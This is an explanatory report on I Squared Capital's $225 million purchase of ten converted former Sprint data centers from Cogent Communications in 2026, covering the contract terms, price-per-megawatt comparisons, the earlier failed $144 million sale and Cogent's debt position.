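# I Squared Capital's purchase of ten Cogent data centers for $225 million

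## The deal in outline and the terms it uses

In June 2026 the investment firm I Squared Capital bought ten data centers in the United States from the internet provider Cogent Communications for $225 million in cash. A data center is a building that supplies power, cooling and network links to computers. I Squared also pledged up to $1 billion to build a company around the ten buildings, which it launched in August as Saragon. Customers can put almost any kind of computer in the buildings, but I Squared has promoted them largely as places to run artificial intelligence close to the people who use it.

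The two sides signed the agreement on Friday, May 22, according to Cogent Communications' *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to the US securities regulator, and announced it on Tuesday, May 26. The formal buyer was "a newly formed entity" sponsored by I Squared, according to the announcement (Cogent Communications, 2026). The sale then had to wait for a federal antitrust review period to end. I Squared had publicly forecast completion in the third quarter, but the sale closed on June 29, two days before the quarter began. The relaunch followed in August, and w.media's *Saragon launches U.S. data center platform with US$ 1 billion capital backing* (2026) reported it on August 21.

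I Squared did not own the buildings for the first five weeks after the announcement, although some early coverage implied that it did. Biswas (2026), reporting for Reuters on May 26, wrote that the firm "has bought" the sites and was committing "a further $1 billion". I Squared had announced only an agreement to buy them and a commitment of up to $1 billion. On May 27, Broadband Breakfast's *Cogent Communications to Sell 10 Data Centers to I Squared Capital* (2026) correctly described the sale as agreed ("has agreed to sell") but omitted the "up to". Lightwave's *Cogent wraps sale of 10 former Sprint Wireline data centers* is inconsistent about the closing, reporting a completed sale at the top and, a few paragraphs down, a sale that the parties still expect to complete.

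The ten buildings are in Phoenix, Arizona; Anaheim, Burbank and Stockton, California; Atlanta, Georgia; Chicago, Illinois; Elkridge, Maryland; Kansas City, Missouri; Nashville, Tennessee; and Houston, Texas. I Squared counts these as nine markets because Anaheim and Burbank are both in greater Los Angeles. Its announcements list Elkridge, a suburb southwest of Baltimore, as Baltimore. The firm says the nine markets have a combined population of more than 63 million, but that figure depends heavily on where each city's boundary is drawn, which I Squared did not explain.

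### The seller and the buyer

Cogent, based in Washington, D.C., is mainly a network company. Its core product is internet transit, which means that businesses and smaller networks pay it to carry their traffic to and from the rest of the internet. It also sells optical wavelengths, which are private links between two places, each using its own color of light on a shared glass fiber. Cogent reported that it served 306 markets worldwide when the deal closed (Cogent Communications, 2026).

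A company like Cogent needs to be inside data centers, where networks meet and large customers keep their machines, but it has little need to own them. At the end of March 2026, according to Lightwave, Cogent sold its services in 1,744 carrier-neutral data centers, meaning buildings where customers can choose among many competing networks, and in 185 data centers of its own. Those 185 had about 211 megawatts of installed power and 1.2 million square feet of floor space. The date of the count suggests that it included the ten buildings in the deal. If so, they held roughly a quarter of the power and a fifth of the floor space in Cogent's own data centers, but made up only about one in twenty of the sites. Cogent had acquired the ten in 2023 along with the long-distance network of the telephone company Sprint.

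I Squared specializes in infrastructure. Sadek Wahba, Gautam Bhandari and Adil Rahmathulla, three executives from Morgan Stanley's infrastructure business, founded the firm in 2012, according to Infrastructure Investor (2024). It moved its headquarters from New York to Miami in 2018. The firm managed more than $40 billion by the end of 2024 and reported $60 billion in May 2026, across more than 100 companies in businesses such as toll roads, power plants, school buses and fiber networks. It already owned a network of data centers in Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean, and in April 2026, a month before the Cogent agreement, it agreed to take a majority stake in Elea, a Brazilian data center operator. The Cogent purchase equals less than half of one percent of the $60 billion, and the full $1 billion would be less than two percent.

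An infrastructure fund gathers money from large investors, including pension funds, and buys assets that people pay to use. The owner of a road collects tolls, and the owner of a data center collects fees from its users. The fund also profits if the asset has risen in value when it sells. In *Infrastructure Is a Booming Asset Class. This Pro Favors 5 Sectors* (Stone, 2026), an interview for the financial weekly Barron's, Wahba described his aim as "singles and doubles" rather than home runs, though the returns Stone reports for the firm's main funds are not modest, generally 15% to 20% a year after costs.

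Money that grows at 15% a year doubles in five years, and at 20% it reaches about two and a half times the original sum. If I Squared held the ten buildings for five years, took out no cash and used no borrowed money, they would have to be worth roughly $450 million to $560 million at the end to match that record, before counting any further investment. Fees received along the way and borrowing would both lower that figure. Even so, a fund with this target has to fill empty space, raise what the space earns, or make the whole business attractive to a later buyer. That is why I Squared's announcements use the word "platform", which in infrastructure investing means a company formed around a first set of assets and enlarged by investment and acquisitions. Saragon is one such company.

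Wahba sounded less enthusiastic about data centers in March than his firm did in May. He told Stone that the American market has "few barriers to entry", that more efficient chips might reduce the number of buildings the industry needs, and that I Squared had been more cautious than other investors. Announcing the Cogent agreement in May, Bhandari called new supply in the nine markets "severely constrained". Both men could be right, since adding a powered, well-connected site inside Los Angeles or Chicago may be much harder than building on open land near a power line. But Bhandari was promoting a purchase, and the announcement included no vacancy rates or construction figures to support his claim.

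### What a data center sells

Data center tenants pay mostly for reliable electricity and cooling. Power comes from the grid, with batteries and generators as backup, and the operator distributes it to rows of metal cabinets that hold the computers. Nearly all the power a computer draws becomes heat, so cooling equipment has to run as long as the computers do. Fiber lines connect the cabinets to outside networks and, often, to other tenants in the building.

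In colocation, the operator rents out space and power, and customers bring their own computers. This differs from cloud computing, where the provider owns the computers too and customers rent time on them. Universities use colocation as well as companies. In 2024, the University of Texas at Austin's supercomputing center, TACC, chose a commercial operator's campus in nearby Round Rock to house its next supercomputer, Horizon (TACC, 2024). This gives TACC a facility with high-capacity power without building it.

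A retail colocation customer takes a cabinet or a few, perhaps to keep a company's records or to place a copy of its website near its readers. A wholesale customer takes a large dedicated block, sometimes a whole hall. I Squared Capital's *Launching Saragon, a U.S. Data Center Platform for AI Inference* adds a category between the two, enterprise colocation, for a corporation's main systems. A building full of retail tenants has many small contracts and needs more staff, while one with a single wholesale tenant is simpler to run but would lose much more of its income if that tenant left.

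Saragon intends to sell all of these. Every service it listed at launch is a form of colocation or a connection that goes with it, so the "AI inference" in its publicity refers to what tenants might do in the buildings. Saragon has not announced plans to buy AI chips or run models itself.

### Training and inference

An AI model of the kind behind a chatbot consists of billions of numbers. During training, computers process an enormous amount of text or other data and repeatedly adjust these numbers until the model's output is good enough. Inference is running the finished model to answer a request. Biswas compares the two to "learning" and "doing".

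Training and inference make different demands on a building. In a large training run, many thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results, so developers pack them together on very large sites, and being near a city matters little. A single inference request needs far fewer chips, so a company can put copies of a model in many places and send each user to a close one. This cuts latency, the delay between a request and the response, because the signal has less far to travel. Distance accounts for only part of the delay, since computing the answer also takes time. An edge data center is a smaller data center placed near the people or businesses it serves, and I Squared intends to use the ten buildings this way.

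Biswas presents the purchase as part of a shift from large, centralized data centers for training toward sites nearer to users for inference. That division is too neat, because companies may use the largest AI sites both to train models and to deploy them, according to *Data Centers*, part of the research group Epoch AI's effort to track those sites. A small building in Burbank thus competes for inference work with giant campuses further away.

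### Megawatts and the size of the portfolio

The industry measures data centers by electrical power more than by floor area, because power usually limits how many computers a building can hold. The unit is the megawatt (MW), which is a million watts. I Squared says the ten buildings have about 53 MW of installed power, or a little over 5 MW each on average. Broadband Breakfast says that is about as much as 40,000 homes need.

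Installed power is the electrical capacity a site is equipped for. A new tenant cannot have all of it, because some goes to cooling and some to existing customers, whose contracts passed to the buyer with the buildings. I Squared blurred this distinction in its May announcement, promising "53 MWs of Immediate Power Availability" under the headline but describing the same 53 MW as installed capacity in the text below. Installed capacity is the safer description to rely on.

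The other measure is about 259,000 square feet of colocation space, which appears to leave out much of the buildings' floor area. Phoenix Business Journal's *Phoenix data center firm raises $1B to repurpose older facilities* (2026) cites county records for a 183,715-square-foot data center that an I Squared affiliate bought in Phoenix and that will house Saragon's headquarters. If that is the Phoenix building from the Cogent sale, as seems likely, its floor area alone equals more than two-thirds of the colocation space in all ten data centers. Outside the colocation space, such a building would hold electrical and cooling equipment, offices, corridors and perhaps rooms not yet fitted out for computers.

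For comparison, one of the largest AI campuses now running is at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips that Amazon owns. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 MW in November 2026, nearly twenty times the 53 MW of all ten Cogent buildings together. The true gap is probably wider, because Epoch AI counts only IT power, which runs the computers but not the cooling. For most operators, it multiplies IT power by about 1.4 to get the power of the whole facility. Dividing the Cogent total by 1.4 would leave about 38 MW for computers, which would make New Carlisle about 27 times as large. Epoch AI reckons that about one in five of its estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. If New Carlisle were smaller than estimated by that factor, it would still have about 740 MW.

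New Carlisle is also still growing, and Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) projects that it will reach 1,925 MW by early 2028. Epoch AI generally tracks only sites that will reach roughly 100 MW when complete, so the ten Cogent buildings combined would be too small for its list.

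## How Cogent turned Sprint's network buildings into data centers

Sprint, best known as a mobile phone company, also ran a long-distance fiber network that carried calls and internet traffic for businesses. T-Mobile bought Sprint in 2020 for its mobile business and had little use for the landline, or "wireline," business. In September 2022, T-Mobile agreed to transfer the wireline business to Cogent, and the deal closed in May 2023.

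Cogent paid one dollar, before adjustments for items such as working capital. T-Mobile agreed to pay Cogent $700 million, formally for internet transit, in twelve monthly payments of about $29.2 million followed by 42 of about $8.3 million. Converge Digest reports payments of $204.2 million for 2024 and $100 million for 2025. Both totals fit that schedule, with five payments at the higher rate and seven at the lower rate in 2024. The last payment is due in November 2027. T-Mobile also owes at least $28 million for leases that Cogent took on, according to Cogent Communications' *CCOI Q3 2025 Earnings Call*.

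T-Mobile was in effect paying Cogent to take over a shrinking business. Dave Schaeffer, Cogent's founder and chief executive, called the money "subsidy payments" in Cogent Communications' *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). Revenue from the Sprint customers fell from $118 million a quarter when the deal closed to $34 million by the second quarter of 2026, partly because Cogent dropped contracts that earned too little. Cogent wanted the fiber, which it uses to sell wavelengths, and the buildings came with it. Schaeffer says Sprint buried its cable unusually deep, and that the fiber Cogent leases from other companies is cut seven times as often.

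### What the buildings were for

Cogent acquired 482 buildings that Sprint had used to house telephone and fiber equipment. *Cogent Completes Conversion of Former Sprint Sites into Data Centers* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes the ones Cogent later converted as technical buildings and switch sites. Switch sites held the machines that connected callers. Other buildings along long-distance routes typically held equipment to boost the light signals, which fade as they travel through fiber.

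Old telephone equipment filled whole rooms and ran day and night, so a large switch site needed a lot of power from the local utility. Phones also had to work during a blackout, so telephone companies installed batteries to carry the load until diesel generators took over. Fiber cables already met in these buildings. A developer starting with an empty lot has to arrange all of this, and a large new grid connection can take years.

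Eventually, a few cabinets of newer equipment could do the work of a room full of switches. The buildings emptied but kept their connections to the power grid. According to Schaeffer, the sites Cogent later put up for sale had been "effectively dormant for close to a decade" before the company converted them.

The main attraction of such a building is its large electrical connection, which is worth little if the utility has promised the power to someone else during ten years of disuse. Schaeffer said Cogent asked each utility whether the power would still be available before spending money on a site, and the utilities confirmed that it would. Prospective buyers have since checked for themselves.

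### The conversion program

Cogent at first planned to spend nothing on the buildings, but it changed its mind within about 18 months of taking them over. Utilities could deliver a total of about 230 MW of power to the buildings, and Cogent judged that such supplies had become scarce.

Cogent converted 125 of the 482 buildings between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to the call transcript in MarketBeat's *Cogent Communications Q4 2025 Earnings Report* (2026). Schaeffer later put the cost at $100 million, an average of $800,000 per building. Cogent's capital expenditure fell from $114.3 million in the first half of 2025 to $73.3 million in the second, and Schaeffer attributed the $41 million drop to the end of much of the work on the Sprint sites. The size of the drop makes his cost figure plausible, since $100 million spread over a year averages $50 million per half-year.

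On the calls, Schaeffer described the work only as reconfiguring and modernizing the sites. Turning a telephone building into a data center usually starts with stripping out old switches and cabling. The electrical system then needs changes, because traditional telephone equipment runs on direct current at about 48 volts, while most servers take alternating current at a higher voltage. Servers also produce more heat per cabinet than most telephone equipment did, so the operator has to add or rearrange cooling. Finally, the building needs cabinets and secure access for customers, since a telephone company may have admitted only its own technicians.

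An average of $800,000 would not buy much new electrical and cooling equipment for a building of several megawatts. Cogent may have spent far more on the large sites than on the small ones, but the total was modest, so it probably also reused much of what Sprint left behind.

Schaeffer told investors in August 2026 that Cogent "took heat" for the $100 million it spent on the conversions and had recovered far more than that by selling just ten of the buildings. The sale price was more than twice the cost of the whole program, but it also covered land, walls and grid connections that Cogent owned before the work began. Cogent could have sold those unconverted, presumably for less, so comparing the sale price with the conversion cost may overstate how profitable the conversions were.

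In its second-quarter results, Cogent Communications (2026) reported net proceeds of $224.2 million from the ten buildings and a gain of $130.7 million, so it had been carrying them on its books at about $93.5 million. Unless nearly all the conversion money went into these ten, much of that book value dates from the takeover. Accounting rules generally require the buyer of a business to record its property at fair value, even if the buyer paid only a dollar. Cogent's figures don't show what the ten would have sold for without the conversion, so the return on the $100 million remains unknown.

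### Why Cogent put 24 sites up for sale

Cogent decided that 24 of the converted buildings were surplus. It would sell them or lease them wholesale, and keep the other 101 for its own business.

Cogent has not published its criteria for choosing the 24 surplus sites, but it seems to have chosen them mostly by size. The 14 still unsold have about 55 MW of installed power, and the ten that I Squared bought have 53 MW. Together, that is roughly half of the 213 MW that Cogent reported across all 187 of its data centers at the end of 2025. The surplus sites averaged about 4.5 MW each, compared with about 0.6 MW for the remaining 163.

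A small site can hold Cogent's own network equipment and a modest number of customers who want a cabinet or two. To fill a 5 MW site, Cogent would need either a great many such customers or one very large one. Either would take a lot of sales effort, and this side business brings in only about 3% of Cogent's revenue, according to MarketBeat's *Cogent Communications Sees Data Center Sale Easing Debt Fears, Reviving Capital Returns*. But size cannot have been the only criterion, because the surplus list includes a building in Pearl City, Hawaii, with just under 1 MW.

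Cogent also paid to keep large buildings while it looked for tenants. Schaeffer put the direct expense of the ten sold sites at about $7 million a year and spoke of the "burn" from the data centers Cogent was marketing. Selling the sites would end that expense and raise cash for Cogent, which had heavy debts.

### The $144 million sale that fell through

Cogent thought it had its first buyer in October 2025, when it signed a non-binding letter of intent to sell two of the 24 data centers, with the land under them, for $144 million in cash. The letter set out the main terms of the deal, but either side could still withdraw before they agreed on a full contract.

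Cogent did not name the buyer or the two sites. Schaeffer told investors in November that the two were among the larger ones, that the buyer was "credible", and that it had shown it could complete the purchase. When Greg Williams, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, asked for the price per megawatt, Schaeffer refused to give it, because disclosing it might cap what other bidders would offer. He said that the two sites were representative of the rest, and that some of the others might sell for more per megawatt.

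The buyer was still investigating the properties at that point. It had hired consultants to verify Cogent's data and inspect the buildings, and was asking the utilities to confirm the available power. Schaeffer thought the power confirmation was probably the most important of these checks. The two sides were also finalizing the purchase agreement.

On February 20, 2026, Schaeffer announced that the deal was off. He said the price had not changed, but the buyer now wanted Cogent to finance part of it. Oladimeji quotes him as saying that part was more than half. In this arrangement, called owner financing, the seller lends the buyer money to complete the purchase. Cogent would have received less than $72 million at closing and a promise of the rest, secured against the buildings. If the buyer had stopped paying, Cogent could have ended up with the data centers again. Cogent wanted cash and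 had backup offers from other parties, so it ended the deal.

This is Cogent's account, and the unnamed buyer may have seen things differently. The buyer may have asked Cogent for a loan of this size because it couldn't raise the money elsewhere, because lenders valued the buildings less highly than it did, or because it preferred Cogent's terms. Nobody ever paid the $144 million, so it is weak evidence of what the two sites were worth.

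Cogent went back to the other bidders, and in February Schaeffer said he hoped to announce something soon. By its first-quarter call, Cogent had a new non-binding letter covering ten of the 24 sites. MarketBeat's *Cogent Communications Q1 Earnings Call Highlights* reported that the total price was substantially more than $144 million and that the buyer had nearly finished its checks. This became the sale to I Squared, which averaged $22.5 million per building. The abandoned deal averaged $72 million, but its two buildings were unusually large. Cogent did not identify them, so they could be among the ten that I Squared now owns or the 14 left over.

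### Are they "purpose-built data centers"?

I Squared's publicity describes all ten buildings as "purpose-built data centers owned fee simple". Lightwave repeats this description in an article that also traces the buildings to Sprint's wireline business. But Schaeffer told investors in August that Cogent had sold ten "former Sprint facilities that we converted into data centers".

A purpose-built data center usually means one designed as a data center from the start. In that sense, the description "purpose-built" conflicts with Cogent's account of converting the buildings, and Cogent's account is more convincing. Cogent did the work and told investors about it both before and after the sale, and its capital spending fell when it said the work had ended. As the seller, Cogent also had good reason to mention it if the buildings had been designed as data centers.

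I Squared's term "purpose-built" makes more sense if it means that the buildings were made for communications equipment. A switch site is more like a data center than a warehouse or an office block is. Like a data center, it houses electronics that must never lose power, and it needs cooling, backup generators and fiber. A fair description would be "purpose-built network sites, converted into data centers in 2024 and 2025".

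That wording would give a prospective tenant information that I Squared's omits. Sprint's designers planned around the weight, heat and layout of telephone equipment, and a conversion has to work within the existing building. A tenant can't tell from either label whether a particular site suits modern AI hardware, because that depends on the site's current power and cooling.

The second half of the sentence is better supported. "Fee simple" legally means outright ownership of land and the buildings on it. Cogent also listed the ten among its owned data centers when it reported the sale.

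### What Cogent kept and what it still wants to sell

At the end of June 2026, Cogent had 172 data centers with 155 MW of installed power, down from 185 and 211 MW three months earlier. The sale to I Squared accounts for nearly all of the drop in power but only ten of the 13 missing sites, and Schaeffer did not mention the other three on the August call. Cogent's total floor space rose from about 1.2 million square feet to more than 1.5 million over the same three months, even though it sold ten large buildings. Cogent must have changed how it counts, or one of the figures is wrong.

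Cogent still keeps network equipment in the ten buildings, renting a small amount of space and power for a few hundred thousand dollars. I Squared is paying Cogent for help during the handover.

The 155 MW appears to include the 14 unsold surplus sites. If Cogent sold all of them, it would have 158 data centers left, with about 100 MW in total. Most of those data centers would be too small to interest a wholesale tenant.

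The 14 vary in size. The largest, in Fort Worth, Texas, has 14 MW, a quarter of the total. The twelve other than Fort Worth and Pearl City average a little over 3 MW, less than the average building I Squared bought. Schaeffer nevertheless considers the unsold sites comparable to the sold ones. He said utilities have confirmed in writing that they can supply some of the unsold sites with more power than Cogent has installed. Cogent wants buyers to pay for that extra power, though less than for power that is ready to use, and this has become a point of negotiation.

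As of August 6, 2026, potential buyers had signed two letters of intent, one for three of the 14 sites and the other for a fourth. Cogent was satisfied that they could pay but had not accepted the letters because it thought the prices were too low. It was discussing many of the other ten sites but had received only verbal interest. Schaeffer thought Cogent would eventually sell most of the 14 sites, and expected to sell them in groups.

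He also suggested that some private equity investors were waiting to see how I Squared's strategy worked out. That may be true, but a seller might also say this when bids are disappointing. His record on these sales is mixed. The buyer he vouched for in November 2025 did not deliver the cash, but the multi-site deal he hoped for in February 2026 went through.

Schaeffer thought it might be best for Cogent to hold off on further sales until early 2027, when he said it would have more losses from earlier years available. A company can often use such losses to reduce the tax on a profit.

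Cogent's business weakened a little further in the meantime. On November 5, Cogent Communications (2026) reported third-quarter revenue of $231.2 million, down from $235.6 million in the second quarter. It also suspended its dividend, according to Telecompaper's *Cogent suspends dividend as revenues fall over 4% in Q3*. Cogent had already cut the dividend to two cents a share per quarter a year earlier, so suspending it saves little, far less than selling even a few of the 14 buildings would raise.

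## The contract and the price per megawatt

Cogent Communications' *Form 8-K* (2026), filed on May 26, includes the purchase agreement, with many of the figures and nearly all the attachments blacked out. The seller was Cogent Fiber, LLC, the Cogent subsidiary that owned the buildings. The buyer was ISQ Citadel Aggregator, L.P., a partnership that had done no business beyond its own formation and this purchase. The general partner that controls it is named after I Squared's fourth global fund, so that fund probably supplied the money.

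Cogent and I Squared had signed a confidentiality agreement on February 20, the day Schaeffer announced that the $144 million deal was off, so I Squared had about three months to study the buildings before committing itself. The contract let I Squared withdraw if its inspections turned up something it disliked, but only from Friday, May 22, to Sunday, May 24. The period was evidently this short because I Squared had already done its main checks.

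### What changed hands

I Squared bought the land and buildings, including any power rights that came with them. It also got the equipment that Cogent owned and used mainly to run the properties, except for items on a list that Cogent withheld. The sale included permits, building plans and some supplier contracts.

Cogent also transferred the parts of its customer contracts that covered colocation, power and cross-connects, which are cables linking one customer's equipment to another's inside a building. Customers that also bought internet transit from Cogent presumably stayed with Cogent for that service. Cogent remained responsible for debts and legal claims from before the closing.

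No staff came with the buildings. Cogent stated in the contract that it had no employees "engaged in the operation or maintenance of the Property". This probably means that no employee worked only on these sites, since Cogent presumably had people maintaining them. I Squared was buying real estate and customer contracts, and it would have to build the organization to run them. That makes the price harder to compare with what investors pay for a whole data center company, which comes with managers, technicians and a sales force.

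I Squared took the buildings "as is", with only limited promises from Cogent about their condition. Cogent vouched for matters such as its customer contracts, permits and compliance with environmental law. The environmental promise is one of a small group with a separate time limit and cap on damages, both redacted. It matters at old telephone sites, where diesel tanks and batteries may have been kept for decades.

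Cogent made no promise in the published text of the contract about how many megawatts the buildings could supply. It had to share any letters, studies and contracts it held about each site's electricity supply, but it disclaimed any general warranty about utilities. If a utility delivered less power than I Squared expected, I Squared would have trouble recovering its losses from Cogent unless it could show fraud or a breach of another promise.

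Cogent's parent company guaranteed certain obligations of Cogent Fiber, the subsidiary that sold the data centers. Buyers often want such a guarantee because a subsidiary can pass the sale money to its parent and have little left to pay a claim. The agreement expressly allowed Cogent Fiber to distribute the proceeds to its owners. The guarantee is among the withheld attachments, so its limits are unknown.

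### The wait for closing

The sale could not close until a waiting period ended under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, the US law that requires companies to notify antitrust authorities before completing larger acquisitions. The standard wait is 30 days, and the authorities can shorten it or ask for more information. Cogent and I Squared agreed to file their notices within ten business days and to request an early end to the wait. They closed 38 days after signing, so either they filed within about a week or the authorities ended the wait early.

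Either side could have ended the agreement if the sale had not closed by November 18, 180 days after signing, unless that side's own serious breach had caused the delay. The date is blacked out in the contract, but Cogent disclosed it in the accompanying notice.

The agreement gave I Squared a stronger remedy than Cogent if the other side backed out. I Squared could have asked a court to force the sale if Cogent had refused to sell, while Cogent could only have kept the deposit if I Squared had refused to pay. The size of the deposit is blacked out, so it is impossible to tell how much it protected Cogent. But the purchase did not depend on I Squared obtaining a loan, and Cogent was not lending it any of the price. Those terms probably mattered to Cogent, because the $144 million deal had fallen apart over financing.

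I Squared also had to buy all ten buildings or none, so it could not choose the best ones and leave Cogent with the rest. It could drop a single site only in unusual cases, such as serious damage or a title defect that no insurer would cover.

### What Cogent kept in the buildings

Cogent reserved a permanent easement, which is a legal right to keep its existing fiber and telecommunications equipment in the ten properties. Cogent can repair and upgrade the equipment, but it needs the owner's consent to take up materially more space. The easement binds anyone who later buys the buildings. Cogent can transfer the easement only to its affiliates and needs the owner's permission to let outside companies use it.

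Without such a right, parts of the long-distance network Cogent took over from Sprint would have depended on a landlord's decisions. I Squared gives up some control of its property, but it benefits from having a large network already in each building.

A separate colocation agreement covers other space and services. The clause that introduces it is badly worded:

> "Purchaser shall license space in the Subject Sites and purchase certain services from Cogent"

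This wording probably means that I Squared licenses space to Cogent and buys services from it, though it could suggest that I Squared is renting space in buildings it has just bought. The first reading fits Schaeffer's later remark that Cogent rents a small amount of space and power in the data centers. Cogent withheld the colocation agreement, so readers of the contract can't tell what the rent is or which services I Squared is buying.

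### Two simple ratios

I Squared paid $225 million for about 53 MW of installed power, or roughly $4.2 million per megawatt. The data centers have 259,000 square feet of colocation space, so the price was about $870 per square foot.

The price per square foot is the weaker of the two ratios. Lightwave describes the 259,000 square feet as "available" colocation space, which could mean all the space meant for customers or only the part still vacant. Either way, the figure seems to leave out much of the floor area, so the price per square foot of total building space must be much lower.

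The price per megawatt doesn't account for the share of the 53 MW that goes to cooling. Dividing by Epoch AI's factor of 1.4 leaves about 38 MW for computers, which raises the price to about $5.9 million per megawatt. Old buildings with inefficient cooling may have a higher factor. At 1.6, only about 33 MW would be left for computers, at about $6.8 million per megawatt.

### Compared with building new

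New data centers cost considerably more. The property firm Cushman & Wakefield put the average US development cost in 2025 at about $11.7 million per megawatt, with costs ranging from about $9 million to $15 million depending on the city. Costs had been rising, so the 2026 figure is probably higher.

Estimates of this kind are usually based on the power available for computers, so $5.9 million per megawatt is the fairer comparison. On that basis, I Squared paid about half the average cost of new capacity. Using $4.2 million would make the discount look closer to two-thirds.

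The lower price alone doesn't make these ten converted telephone buildings a bargain, because a new data center comes with unused generators, modern cooling and a layout designed for current computers. With 38 MW of capacity, I Squared could spend about $220 million on upgrades, nearly as much as it paid for the buildings, before its total cost per megawatt rose from $5.9 million to $11.7 million, the 2025 average for new data centers. Whether that would be enough depends on what AI hardware needs.

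The comparison with new buildings also leaves out the wait for a grid connection. If a developer would have to wait years for one in Burbank or Chicago, a buyer might reasonably pay more for an old building that already has one than its construction cost would suggest.

### Compared with other deals

For comparison, investors including BlackRock and Nvidia agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers at a value of about $40 billion, including debt. Aligned had more than 5,000 MW of capacity, so the price was up to $8 million per megawatt, nearly twice what I Squared paid.

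But the 5,000 MW included both data centers already running and ones that Aligned had only planned. If, for illustration, a fifth of it was operating, the price would be $40 million per operating megawatt, and much of that would have paid for land, power agreements, signed tenants and the company's ability to build the rest. The 53 MW in the Cogent sale is all installed, so the two prices per megawatt measure different things.

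Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that was converting its sites for AI, is a closer comparison because it was also putting old power connections to new use. In July 2025 the AI cloud company CoreWeave agreed to buy it for shares then worth about $9 billion. Core Scientific had about 1,300 MW of total power, so the offer came to roughly $6.9 million per megawatt. The offer's value changed with CoreWeave's share price, and Core Scientific's shareholders rejected it in October because they considered it too low.

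| Deal or estimate | Price | Megawatts counted | Price per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten Cogent buildings | $225 million | 53, installed | $4.2 million |
| The same, computers only | $225 million | About 38, estimated | $5.9 million |
| Average new US data center, 2025 | Varies | Power for computers | $11.7 million |
| Core Scientific offer, rejected | About $9 billion | About 1,300, total | $6.9 million |
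| Aligned Data Centers | About $40 billion | Over 5,000, running and planned | Up to $8 million |

The abandoned sale of two Cogent sites would have been a better comparison than any of these, but Schaeffer refused to give its price per megawatt.

Even two deals that count megawatts the same way can be hard to compare. Imagine two 5 MW buildings that each sell for $21 million, or $4.2 million per megawatt. One has tenants and earns its owner $2 million a year after expenses, a 9.5% return. The other is empty. Most investors would much prefer the first, but a company that wanted to fill a whole site with its own AI computers might prefer the second, since it wouldn't have to wait for tenants to leave.

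Age matters because a buyer may soon have to replace worn generators, batteries or cooling equipment, a cost the purchase price doesn't include. Power density also matters. A building might have 5 MW but deliver only a few kilowatts to each cabinet, which is enough for ordinary servers but far too little for many AI systems. Its 5 MW would count the same in the price per megawatt as 5 MW in a building ready for AI.

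The low price per megawatt is about what one would expect for buildings that are old, small and probably far from full. It is also consistent with I Squared having found good sites that other investors overlooked. Because the ratio fits both explanations, it is not evidence that Cogent sold too cheaply.

### The gain and the book value

Cogent Communications' second-quarter results imply a book value of about $93.5 million for the ten data centers, or about $1.8 million per megawatt. The $225 million price was 2.4 times book value.

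Cogent's net proceeds were $224.2 million, only $0.8 million below the $225 million price. The difference was small partly because Cogent apparently owed no sales commission, as both sides stated in the contract that they had used no broker.

The $130.7 million gain combines any rise in the market since 2023, any value that the conversion added beyond its cost, and any error in the original valuation, so it can't be read simply as the premium that I Squared paid for the AI boom. The gain is measured against book value, which isn't a reliable guide to what the buildings were worth. Book value starts from an accounting valuation or past spending, then falls as the owner depreciates the buildings and equipment. Cogent would not normally raise it because electricity connections had become scarce.

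The gain shows that Cogent had not overstated the value of these buildings on its books. It is weaker evidence about the 14 it still wants to sell, since those may have been valued differently and nobody has yet paid for them.

### The Phoenix deed

An I Squared affiliate paid $8.3 million for a 183,715-square-foot data center in Phoenix, according to county records reported by Phoenix Business Journal. This is probably Cogent's Phoenix building, which the purchase agreement places at 1530 East Roeser Road. The agreement allowed I Squared to set up a separate company to own each site, which would explain why an affiliate was the buyer.

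The deed price of $8.3 million is surprisingly low for one of the ten buildings. It is about $45 per square foot and only 3.7% of the total price. At the average of $4.2 million per megawatt, it would buy about 2 MW, which seems very little for such a large building.

Phoenix may have little power for its size. If $8.3 million was the whole amount assigned to it, the other nine buildings cost an average of about $24 million each. But the deed price may cover only the land and building. Under the agreement, Cogent transferred movable equipment through a bill of sale and customer contracts through a separate assignment, and the two sides could have assigned value to those too. I find the second explanation at least as plausible, but I can't tell from the deed alone which is right.

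The buyer and seller also had some freedom in dividing the price among the buildings, since the division did not change the total. They agreed on an amount for each building in an attachment that Cogent withheld. According to the contract, these amounts serve only accounting and transfer taxes. However, the title insurance for each building had to match its assigned price, and I Squared would have deducted that price if it had dropped a site. Both sides therefore had reasons to avoid absurd figures, but they did not need each one to match what the building would sell for alone.

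The deed is good evidence that an I Squared affiliate acquired a large building in Phoenix at a recorded price of $8.3 million. It does not justify applying $45 per square foot to the other nine data centers, or concluding that I Squared got the Phoenix site for a fraction of its value.

### Why the return is unknown

Property investors usually judge a price by its yield, which is the yearly income after operating expenses divided by the price. The income from these ten data centers is not public. Cogent had to give I Squared a revenue report and copies of the customer contracts, but the published agreement contains neither. In their prepared remarks in August, Cogent's executives gave the sale price and the gain but no rent or earnings for the ten sites. They break down the company's revenue by type of customer and network connection, not by building.

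By a rough estimate, the sites' existing income appears small for the price. To earn 8% on $225 million, I Squared would need $18 million a year after expenses. Schaeffer said the sites' direct expenses were about $7 million a year, so if those stayed the same, the sites would need about $25 million in annual revenue. Cogent's entire colocation business, across more than 170 data centers, brings in about 3% of the company's revenue, or roughly $28 million a year at the second-quarter rate. The ten buildings are very unlikely to have earned $25 million of that, especially after standing mostly unused for a decade.

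This test doesn't give a reliable figure for the return. The sites may have made a modest profit or lost money under Cogent, and I Squared's expenses will differ from Cogent's because it has to hire its own staff. Any upgrades will also add to the investment it needs to earn a return on. Judging by the numbers, I Squared seems to have paid mainly for capacity it hopes to fill. How good the price looks will depend on how quickly tenants come and what they pay.

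## How Cogent used the money to cut its debt

Cogent sold the data centers when it badly needed cash. At the end of June 2026, after the sale, it still had about $2.3 billion of debt, including $750 million of notes due in June 2027. Cogent did not have $750 million and planned to repay the notes by borrowing from new lenders. The money from the sale was meant to make that easier, but as of November Cogent had not found a new loan.

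### Debts and earnings before the sale

Cogent's revenue had fallen for twelve quarters in a row, by Schaeffer's count. Cogent reported that the former Sprint customers supplied 42% of its revenue when it took them over in 2023, but only 15% in the second quarter of 2026. Revenue from the rest of the business grew from $155 million to $200 million a quarter over those three years, which offset only about half of the revenue lost from the former Sprint customers.

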